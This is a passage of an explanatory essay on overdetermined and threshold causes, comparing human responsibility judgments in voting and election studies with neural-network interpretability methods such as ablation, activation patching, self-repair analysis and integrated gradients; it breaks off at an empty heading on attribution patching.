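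People's judgments follow this order. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The professor's average was 2.2, while participants tended to disagree that the assistant caused it. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7 and found averages of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant did the same thing in both versions. Halpern and Hitchcock infer that people judge causes partly by comparing them.

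Normality can also explain why some causes seem remote. In an old Irish case, a lit match set fire to rum on a ship, the ship burned, the insurer lost a fortune, and an insurance executive killed himself. The match led to his death only because there was rum nearby, other material to burn, insurance on the ship and an unstable executive. The insurer's loss needed only the unstable executive, so it has a more normal witness and ranks higher than the match as a cause of the death.

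For a threshold cause, taking normality into account can rule out an input that supplied more than the others. Suppose a supplied more than b or c and is usually present, while b and c are usually absent. The most normal situation with the output off is then the one in which only a is present, and this is a witness for both b and c. Every witness for a removes a, which is unusual, and leaves b or c in place. By Halpern and Hitchcock's rough guidelines, such a situation is neither more nor less normal than what happened, so it doesn't qualify as a witness in their revised definition, and a isn't a cause at all. They treat the oxygen in a fire as a background condition for a similar reason. This is a poor guide to which inputs made up a sum, though it may be how people talk about fires. Halpern and Hitchcock also leave open the voting problems raised by Livengood and by Glymour and colleagues.

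### Experiments with teams and committees

Experiments can test whether people share Chockler and Halpern's sense of distance. KCUR (2013), a public radio station in Kansas City, illustrates the idea with three soldiers who all shoot. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and should seem less responsible than a lone shooter (1) but more responsible than a member of a ten-person firing squad (1/10). According to KCUR, experiments by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that the measure fit people's judgments well. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) claims more cautiously that the measure captures how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level".

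Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, describe a result from earlier team experiments that distance alone can't explain. Two teammates both fail at a task. If one success would have been enough, each teammate was pivotal. If the team needed both to succeed, neither was pivotal, and each had a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Yet participants held a teammate more responsible in the second case.

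Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan explained this by adding criticality, which measures how important a person's success seemed before anyone knew the results:

criticality = 1 − p(team succeeds | person fails) / p(team succeeds | person succeeds)

If the team needs both members to succeed, each has a criticality of 1. If one success is enough and each person has an even chance of succeeding, criticality is 1 − 0.5/1, or 0.5. Lagnado and colleagues varied the team's task and the members' performances, and found that criticality and distance from being pivotal each affected judgments.

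Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum then studied committees, which are threshold cases in the strict sense. They recruited 208 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study's 170 situations varied the committee's size (three or five members), the members' party affiliations and votes, and the number of votes required to pass a policy, covering every possible threshold. Each participant saw 17 situations and rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the responsibility of members who had voted with the outcome.

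People assigned members more responsibility the closer their vote came to being pivotal, whatever the threshold. They also assigned more to members who voted differently from most of their colleagues. When a policy failed, members of the party that supported it received more responsibility than members of the other party, but affiliation made no significant difference when a policy passed. This fits the proposed explanation, because criticality and surprise would both increase the responsibility of the supporting party's members when a policy fails but would have opposing effects when it passes.

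A statistical model with degree of responsibility and criticality explained 33% of the variation in average ratings. Replacing criticality with two measures of how expected the vote was raised this to 54%. A model with all of these factors, plus whether the policy passed, explained 62%. In that last model, raising the degree of responsibility from 0.2 to 1 added only about 12 points to the predicted rating, with the other factors held constant. Since that is a fivefold increase in degree, the measure seems to put cases roughly in the right order but exaggerate the differences between them.

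The ratings also mix causation with judgments of character. A later study of voting, *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021), tested a model that combined the causal role of a person's action with what the action revealed about the person. Only the causal role could apply to a cause that isn't a person.

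### Correlation across possible outcomes

Quillien and Barlev (2022), in *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, asked about causes directly and used a real threshold case, the 2020 US presidential election. A candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win, and Joe Biden won 306. California was the only state he couldn't have won without.

On 29 November 2020, Quillien and Barlev showed 207 politically informed Americans a map of the election results. For each of the 26 states the researchers counted as Biden wins, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that he "won the presidency because he won" that state. The researchers compared the average ratings with several models of causal judgment, including Chockler and Halpern's.

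Their preferred model starts from the idea that people imagine other ways events might have gone, and imagine likely alternatives more often. Across these possibilities, the strength of a cause is

(average change in the outcome when the cause changes) × (standard deviation of the cause / standard deviation of the outcome)

The standard deviation measures how much something varies. If a, b and c are each present half the time, independently, the average change for each equals its Banzhaf index, 1/2. The inputs and the output have the same standard deviation, so the strength is also 1/2. The two measures differ when some factors are more predictable than others.

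Quillien and Barlev illustrate this with Bob, who finds history easy and mathematics hard, and passes both exams. People tend to say he graduated because he passed mathematics if he needed both exams, and because he passed history if either was enough. If his chances of passing were 90% in history and 50% in mathematics, the strengths are about 0.30 for history and 0.90 for mathematics when he needs both, and about 0.69 and 0.23 when either is enough. The degree of responsibility is the same for both exams in each case. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking also ranks them equally when either exam is enough, because the only witness for each exam is the situation in which Bob fails both.

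For the election, Quillien and Barlev used tens of thousands of simulated results from forecasts by FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*. The table gives the correlation of each model with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Effect size across possible outcomes | 0.77 with either forecast |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.57 or 0.62, depending on the forecast |
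| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 0.36 |

The necessity and sufficiency model combines whether the result depended on a state with how often winning that state would have turned a loss into a win. Quillien and Barlev could calculate it for only 12 or 21 states. The effect size model did better on those states, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75.

The degree of responsibility predicted participants' ratings poorly because it depends only on electoral votes. It ranks California first, but participants rated Arizona and Georgia higher, which Biden might easily have lost. They also rated Wisconsin above California, which has more than five times as many electoral votes. Trump voters gave lower ratings overall than Biden voters, but the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.97 across states.

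Quillien and Barlev also tested a model based on the probability that a state was both necessary and sufficient for the result. In an election, this is the probability that the state is pivotal, which is the Banzhaf count with forecast odds instead of equal odds. This model fitted participants' judgments less well than the effect size model, which suggests that people care about how uncertain a state was as well as how likely it was to be pivotal. But the evidence comes from one election, and the study used forecasts as a proxy for participants' beliefs.

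The model that best matches people's judgments also gives a low score to a threshold cause that is almost always present. Suppose a is present 95% of the time, while b and c are each present half the time, all independently. Each input is pivotal in half of the possible situations, but a hardly varies, so its score is only about 0.24, while b and c each score about 0.56.

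## Ablation and activation patching of model components

Quillien and Barlev had to rely on forecasts to estimate how the 2020 election might have gone if one state had voted differently. Researchers who study a neural network can change one component and run the network again. The result is exact, but it depends on how they change the component and how they score the effect. A threshold cause can score close to zero under many of the usual choices.

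### Noising and denoising

Activation patching needs two inputs, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Each component's score is how far patching it moves the answer from one city towards the other.

The clean run shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted run does not. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, which tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, neither result implies the other. Ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or an average, resembles noising but doesn't use a second prompt.

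In the running example, suppose a, b and c have their usual values of 3, 2 and 2 in the clean run and are all 0 in the corrupted run.

| Patched | Sum after noising | Fall in smooth output | Sum after denoising | Rise in smooth output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 (on) | 0.119 | 3 (off) | 0.119 |
| b or c | 5 (on) | 0.0025 | 2 (off) | 0.0025 |
| Idle d | 7 (on) | 0 | 0 (off) | 0 |
| The sum itself | 0 (off) | almost 1 | 7 (on) | almost 1 |

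With the hard threshold, patching a single input does not change the output in either direction. Input a scores about 0.12 in both directions with the smooth version. The two scores are so close because the threshold of 3.5 is exactly half the total.

Patching the sum has its full effect in both directions, because the sum's clean value already includes what a, b and c supplied. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head alone doesn't, so an experimenter who only denoised would find the neuron and miss the head it depends on.

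The scale of the score also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a language model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is an even cruder measure. It can hide a significant contributor whose removal isn't enough to cross a threshold, or make one contributor look like the only one that matters because its removal happened to cross the threshold.

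In the smooth example, the quantity inside the sigmoid, 4 × (sum − 3.5), serves as the logit. It is 14 in the clean run. Noising a lowers it by 12, and noising b or c lowers it by 8, so the scores are proportional to the contributions of 3, 2 and 2. Changing the scale solves the problem here because the threshold is the network's last step. If the output fed into further components, removing a would change their input from 0.999999 to 0.881, and no choice of final score would recover the difference that the threshold had shrunk.

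### AND, OR and the structures in between

Suppose a component C is active only if A and B both are. Noising either one switches C off, so noising detects both. Denoising just one has no effect because the other still has its corrupted value. If C needs only one of A and B, noising just one has no effect because the other keeps C active, but denoising either one activates C.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a further structure, the ADDER gate, which passes on the sum of its inputs. Patching finds these inputs in both directions, since each one changes the sum. They build all three gates in a tiny network where two attention heads feed one unit. For the AND and OR gates, each head supplies 1 when active, and x is the total that reaches the unit:

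- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. When both heads are active, x is 2 and both gates give 1. When only one is active, x is 1, so the AND gate gives 0 and the OR gate gives 1. The two gates therefore take the same sum and differ only in their thresholds.

The running example needs any two of its three inputs, which puts it between AND and OR. Moving the threshold shows how wide this middle region is. Noising detects an input if its contribution is at least the margin, and denoising detects it if its contribution exceeds the threshold. With a total of 7, noising detects b when the threshold is 5 or more, and denoising detects b when the threshold is below 2. Neither method detects b when the threshold is at least 2 but below 5. For a, this range is narrower, at least 3 but below 4, because a contributes more.

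The gate an experimenter finds also depends on the prompts. Suppose the corrupted prompt removes a and b but leaves c at 2. Denoising a now gives a sum of 5 and denoising b gives 4. Either one turns the output on, so a and b look like an OR gate. If instead b is absent from both runs, a and c look like an AND gate. In each case, patching can't reveal the input that is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda make a practical version of this point when they advise using closely matched prompts to explore a network, partly because this makes denoising more sensitive.

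Chen and colleagues use the two directions to sort the connections in a network. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. With the hard threshold, testing a, b and c one at a time finds none of them in either direction, so the method would omit all three. Chen and colleagues hold that any circuit is a combination of the three gates. "Any two of three" is logically equivalent to "a and b, or a and c, or b and c", but a network that simply adds its inputs has no components that correspond to these pairs.

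Some search methods leave a connection patched if it seems unimportant and then test the next one. If such a method noises the inputs in the order a, b, c, it discards a and keeps b and c. Denoising in the same order also selects b and c. The sorting rule would then label b and c an ADDER gate and omit a, the largest contributor.

### Mueller's argument

Mueller describes two neurons that both raise the activation of a later component. Either one alone brings it close to its usual level, and adding the other raises it little further, perhaps because the later component responds along an S-shaped curve and is already near the top. Ablating either neuron therefore changes very little, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither contributes. Mueller expects such cases because redundancy is common in trained networks. For example, researchers can often remove many of a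 network's parameters, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. He infers that ablation studies probably miss more components than researchers assume, and that nobody knows which kinds.

One reply he considers is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. He answers that the missed components may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will consistently miss the components that encode those kinds, and the resulting account of the network will be biased as well as incomplete.

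The other reply is that overdetermination is a problem only for theories that treat causation as all-or-nothing, whereas a network's effects come in degrees. Mueller answers that when several components push a later one to about the same level, their individual effects are still small. Mueller adds that researchers' cut-offs again sort components into causes and non-causes, as the cut-off of 0.01 did for b and c.

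He advises combining ablation with the opposite test, injecting a high activation into a component that is currently inactive. This is enough to find the members of an OR gate. It doesn't help with a threshold that needs several contributions, because *a* alone can't turn the output on. Injecting an activation much higher than 3 would turn it on, but this would show what *a* could do at a value it never had.

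As Mueller acknowledged, the argument's main weakness in 2024 was the lack of a confirmed case in a large language model.

### Evidence from language models

Chen and colleagues tested their gates in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task called indirect object identification. The model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's predictions. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function (for example, several attention heads that detect repeated patterns), while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different functions.

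This suggests that interchangeable components exist, but it isn't quite the evidence that Mueller lacked. The method classes a connection as part of an OR gate because noising does not detect it, so removing one such connection is expected to have little effect. Chen and colleagues also describe the inputs to an OR gate as "backups or interchangeable", which leaves open whether they all contributed in the intact model.

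Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report a stronger case in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts. After "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Without these neurons, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential".

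The researchers measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually gave almost none. They then tried all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts:

| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
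|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| The same two and one more | 2.20 |
| All except the strongest | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Single-neuron ablation would therefore give all six neurons scores close to zero. Yet one of them lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 when it is the only one left. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the votes are unequal and can partly replace each other. The pattern resembles the running example, where removing any one input leaves the output on and removing two turns it off. We would expect roughly this pattern if the neurons added to a total and the prediction suffered only after the total had lost a substantial part.

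When the strongest neuron was removed, the other five can't have changed in response, as a backup would, because it sits in the last of the six layers and doesn't influence earlier ones. Components in later layers could still have compensated. The test was also unusual because the researchers had already switched off almost all the other neurons of the same type in those six layers. Using KL divergence adds to the effect too, because it grows roughly with the square of a small change and so makes small changes look even smaller. With these reservations, the result is close to the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller had not seen in 2024.

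This result doesn't show that such redundancy is common. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found also account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports another case of redundancy, in which ablating a single unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 on a similar scale, even though the model was using the feature that unit carried. According to the paper, training had spread the feature over many units. But the model has layers specially designed to compute logical operations, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

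### Self-repair

Earlier work had shown that ablation can also do little damage because other components take over. In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. They found attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, which they called name movers. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying.

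Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one is 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating all three name movers changes it by only 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the eight known backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and named it the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, and the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to notice. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to the step that rescales activations between layers, and part to a few neurons that normally counteract an earlier component and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair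 is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

Mueller classifies these cases as preemption. A backup component, like the second assassin, changes its behavior when the first cause is removed. Suppose a network has a = 3, b = 2 and a backup g that is 0 while a is present but rises to 2.5 when a is absent. Removing a lowers the total from 5 to 4.5, so the output stays on. But if the experimenter removes a and holds g at 0, the total falls to 2 and the output goes off. In the running example, holding b and c at their actual values makes no difference, because neither is a backup.

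An experimenter can run this test on a real network by freezing the suspected backups at the values they had in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the backups their method had identified, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply, as we would expect from compensation. The result also matches Halpern's modified definition. With g held at its actual value of 0, the output depends on a, so a is a cause by itself. In the running example, a is only part of a cause.

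A score of zero is correct for a dormant backup, which contributed nothing to the original output, but a low score is misleading for the name movers, which did contribute. Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In a case of preemption, simple ablation finds the primary cause only if the backup compensates partially. If the backup compensates fully, ablation misses both, so Mueller's claim that it would miss only the backup doesn't hold in every case.

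Recent work questions whether the backups are really dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are counterweights, which already push against the answer in the intact model in proportion to an earlier component's signal. Removing that component releases the opposition, and this looks like help arriving. To test the idea, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and changed the strength of the main component's signal step by step. A backup that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal falls far enough and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond along a straight line:

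contribution = baseline + γ × signal strength

Here γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 downstream units that the main components could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

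If this is right, preemption is the wrong description of those cases, because no rival cause takes over after the ablation. Suppose the running example had an extra input that always equals −a/2. The total would be 3 + 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 5.5. Removing a would also remove the extra input's −1.5, so the total would fall to 4. This fall of 1.5 is smaller than the 3 that a supplies directly, but it correctly measures a's net effect on the total.

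The evidence doesn't yet support this for self-repair in general, because the main experiments used a single true-or-false task and units selected because their output visibly promotes or suppresses words related to truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both mechanisms in Pythia-410M, a small language model. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one at a time, the backup response grew and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to these two groups, the backup heads no longer responded, but the suppressing heads still increased their contribution.

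A network can have both self-repair and a threshold. The total input may be well above the threshold, while some of the inputs also compensate when others are removed.

### What replaces the component

Researchers have never agreed whether to replace an activation with zero, an average or a value from a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports one argument for using a different input, that zeros and averages can take the network too far from activations it could actually have. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which two neurons' activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the circle's centre, which no input produces.

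Suppose that a is 3 on half of all prompts and 0 on the other half, and take a prompt on which a, b and c are all present. The choice of replacement changes a's score in the smooth version as follows:

| Replacement for a | Sum | Fall in smooth output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 0.119 |
| Average, 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.0003 |
| Value from a random prompt | 4 or 7 | 0.06 on average |

Replacing a with its average leaves half of its contribution in place, and the score falls by a factor of more than 300. If a were 3 on every prompt, its average would also be 3, and the replacement would change nothing. Ablation with an average therefore measures how far a component's contribution departs from its average, and a contribution that is the same on every prompt scores zero.

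Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the input that the network needed. It can also cause what they call spoofing, where it misleads later parts of the network, for example by making them treat one input as another. To measure only deletion, they search for the constant value that does the least average damage over a set of prompts and use it as the replacement, a method they call optimal ablation. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less average damage, so they attribute any extra damage from other methods to spoofing.

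They compared the methods on the attention heads and other large components of GPT-2 small, again on the name task. For the median component, the score from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the score from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from the average and 17.7% of that from a random prompt. By their account, most of the damage that the usual methods measure isn't due to the loss of the component's information.

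This is a good reason to distrust a *high* score from zero ablation, but it worsens the error for a threshold cause, whose score was already too low. Optimal ablation also measures something slightly different. A component that supplies 3 units on every prompt carries no information about the prompt, so a constant of 3 replaces it perfectly and its score is 0, even if the output could not have come on without it.

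The same replacement can also be a large change on one prompt and a small one on another. Ahmad and colleagues compare the replacement to a dose that the experimenter hasn't chosen. If a component's activation is 3 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, setting it to zero on the true statement changes it three times as much as swapping in the value from the false one. If the values are 3 and 0, the two replacements are identical. An average score over many prompts therefore combines the effects of large and small changes.

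### Averaging over prompts

Averaging over prompts can lower a component's score even when every perturbation is the same size. Suppose one component determines the output on 3 prompts out of 100 and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.03. Another component that shifts the output by 0.05 on every prompt, but never determines it, ranks higher. A cut-off of 0.04 would keep the second component and discard the first.

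A threshold cause can get the same average while contributing on every prompt. Suppose that a supplies 3 units on all 100 prompts, that b and c are both present on 97 of them, and that only one of b and c is present on the other 3. With the hard threshold, removing a turns the output off only on those 3 prompts, so a scores 0.03, the same as an input that is active on only 3 prompts and decides each of them. The average here measures how often the margin is small enough for a to be pivotal, much as the Banzhaf index does for votes.

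Mueller recommends testing on varied prompts partly because components that explain only a few inputs would then be less likely to pass the cut-off. That makes sense when the goal is a short description of how a network usually performs a task. But explaining why the network gave one particular answer requires finding an actual cause, and an average over other prompts may provide very little information about it.

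The alternative is to keep the results for each prompt. Shilov and colleagues treat a group of neurons as necessary on a prompt if removing it produces a KL divergence of at least 0.7, then count the prompts that meet this threshold. A single summary figure would have hidden the variation in their results for the "an" group. The median divergence was 4.99, but removing the group hardly affected some prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", which the model still completed with "example".

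## Gradient attribution and saturation

Patching every component of a network takes at least one run per component. A single backward pass, the same calculation that networks use in training, gives the gradient of the output with respect to every component at once, so researchers often score components by gradients instead. But a gradient describes only what happens very close to the actual values, which becomes a problem when a unit's output levels off. Consider a network with one input:

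f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a method that scores x by its gradient gives it no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to show that gradients alone are a poor way to assign credit for an output.

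A unit in this state, with a nearly flat output and a gradient close to zero, is saturated. Removing x would still reveal its effect, because the output would return to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a version of this network in which removal also fails. They replace x with the sum of two inputs, each equal to 1, which makes the network an OR gate like the one Chen and colleagues later built. Both gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. Saturation makes the gradient fail in both networks, but removal fails only in the second, because the output is overdetermined.

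### Differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, compares two states of the network. The user chooses a reference input that represents a neutral state, such as an all-black image, and runs the network on it. DeepLIFT then explains the difference between the actual output t and the reference output t⁰ by dividing it among the inputs:

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = t − t⁰

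Each C is one input's contribution. DeepLIFT calculates these contributions backwards through the network. When a unit sums its inputs, each input contributes its weight times its change from the reference. For a nonlinear function such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input.

In the OR gate, with a reference of two zeros, the sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and each input gets 1/2. In the running example, with a reference of three zeros, the sum rises by 7 and the output by 1, so a gets 3/7, and b and c get 2/7 each. This works even with the hard threshold, because the ratio depends only on the values at the reference and at the actual input.

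The ratio rule can miss a cause when a unit outputs the smaller of two inputs. A network can compute min(i₁, i₂) as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). If i₁ is 3 and i₂ is 2, the first term contributes 3 to i₁'s score and the second subtracts 3, so i₁ gets 0 and i₂ gets 2, even though removing i₁ would reduce the output from 2 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately to handle such cases. Removing one input at a time would detect both i₁ and i₂ here, but it fails on the OR gate, where DeepLIFT succeeds.

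### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues start from conditions that any attribution method should meet. They use the word baseline for what DeepLIFT calls a reference. Two of their conditions are:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

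Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs between the input and the baseline, that feature must account for the whole change in output. When several features differ, sensitivity requires nothing, but completeness still fixes the sum of the attributions. In the running example, the attributions must add up to 1 if the baseline lacks a, b and c. If the baseline lacks only a, the hard threshold gives the same output for the input and the baseline, so neither condition requires any credit for a.

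Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives x an attribution of 1.

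In the smooth running example, the three inputs grow together from 0, so the sum is 7α. The output depends only on this sum, so at every point the gradient is the same for a, b and c. Their attributions are therefore in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2. The attributions add up to almost exactly 1, so a gets about 3/7, and b and c get about 2/7 each.

A program approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 50 points were more than enough to come within 5% of the integral. In the running example, the attributions add up to about 0.61 with only five points, because too few of the points fall where the output is rising.

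Integrated gradients also handles the other inputs that earlier tests got wrong. The opposing input e = −1 gets a score of −1/6, and the negative sign distinguishes it from a, b and c. The input f could have turned the output off but was 0. It has the largest gradient, but its score is 0 because it equals its baseline value.

The input d = 0.2 is harder to judge. Its attribution is 0.2/7.2, or about 3%. But with a hard threshold and inputs that are either present or absent, the presence of d never decides whether the output is on, so its Shapley value is 0. Someone who counts every contributing input as a cause will accept 3%, but that figure is misleading for someone who wants to know which inputs could have made a difference.

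The shares also don't reflect the margin. They stay at 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 if we move the threshold to 6, where all three inputs are necessary, or to 1, where any one is enough. Integrated gradients therefore credits overdetermined causes without showing that they are overdetermined.

### Paths and baselines

We could also bring in the inputs along a different path. Sundararajan and colleagues call any method that adds up gradients along such a path a path method. They cite a theorem by Friedman that only path methods always satisfy completeness and three further conditions:

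- A feature that the function ignores gets nothing.
- If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, a condition called implementation invariance.

They then prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetrical inputs equally. Other paths give very different results for the smooth example:

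| Path from the baseline of zeros | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| a, then b, then c | 0.119 | 0.878 | 0.002 |
| c, then a, then b | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| b, then c, then a | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.878 |

In the last row, input a gets the same score as it does from removal. Removing an input measures the effect of adding it after all the others, when the output is already on.

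The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline also has a = 3 but lacks b and c, a gets 0, and b and c get about 0.44 each. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a neutral prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a baseline based on what they want to compare the input against, and sometimes to average over several baselines.

DeepLIFT, unlike integrated gradients, lacks implementation invariance. Its ratios don't combine across layers as gradients do, so it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, but a network's internal details can matter for actual causes. Suppose i₁ and i₂ are both 1, and one network computes min(1, i₁ + i₂). A second network computes p = min(1, i₁) and then adds only what is still missing, min(1 − p, i₂). The two networks agree on all non-negative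 inputs, and integrated gradients gives each input 1/2 in both. But in the second network i₁ supplies the whole output and i₂ adds nothing, like an assassin's idle backup. Attributions that depend only on the function can't distinguish this preemption from overdetermination.

### Noise from the flat part of the path

The integrated gradients path crosses the steep part of the curve, so we might expect most of the attribution to come from there. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), using three image classifiers and 2,500 photographs. They split each path at the point where the output had completed 90% of its rise, then calculated attributions for each part separately.

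In the classifier Inception-v3, 90% of the rise occurred, on average, in the first 28% of the path. The rest of the path accounted for only the remaining 10%, but the absolute values of its pixel attributions summed to about 2.5 times the total for the first part. In the other two classifiers, the ratio was about 1.8.

This is possible because the output can be flat along the path without being flat in every direction. Brightening one pixel may raise the score while brightening another lowers it, and the two effects cancel. In the running example, all three inputs act through one sum, so their gradients vanish together and the flat part adds very little.

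The attributions from the flat part also looked noisier. To compare rankings, Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the highest-ranked and the other with the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area indicates a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for the steep part, 0.16 for the flat part and 0.25 for the whole path. However, Sundararajan and colleagues had avoided such tests because an altered image may lower the output simply by looking unnatural.

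### The same attributions for different models

Suppose a second model divides the sum of a, b and c by 7. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients again gives 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. But removing b lowers this model's output by 2/7 and the smooth threshold model's output by only 0.0025. We therefore can't infer the effect of removing b from the attributions.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

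In their set-up, a user sees only the attributions and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves within some distance of the actual input, such as whether the output increases or decreases as a feature increases. If the range of possible models is rich enough, no way of choosing is reliably better than guessing. Neural networks generally meet this condition, because they can behave one way near the input and differently on the way to the baseline. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that raising a feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that changing it has no effect.

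Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew the second inference, concluding from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's survival results. The theorems concern the worst case over all models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times with the relevant changes.

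That is good advice for predicting the effect of a change. For b, following it means using the removal test again, which correctly shows that removing b changes almost nothing. The theorems show that b's 2/7 does not predict the effect of removal, but they don't show that it is a bad description of b's share of the total.

### Attribution patching

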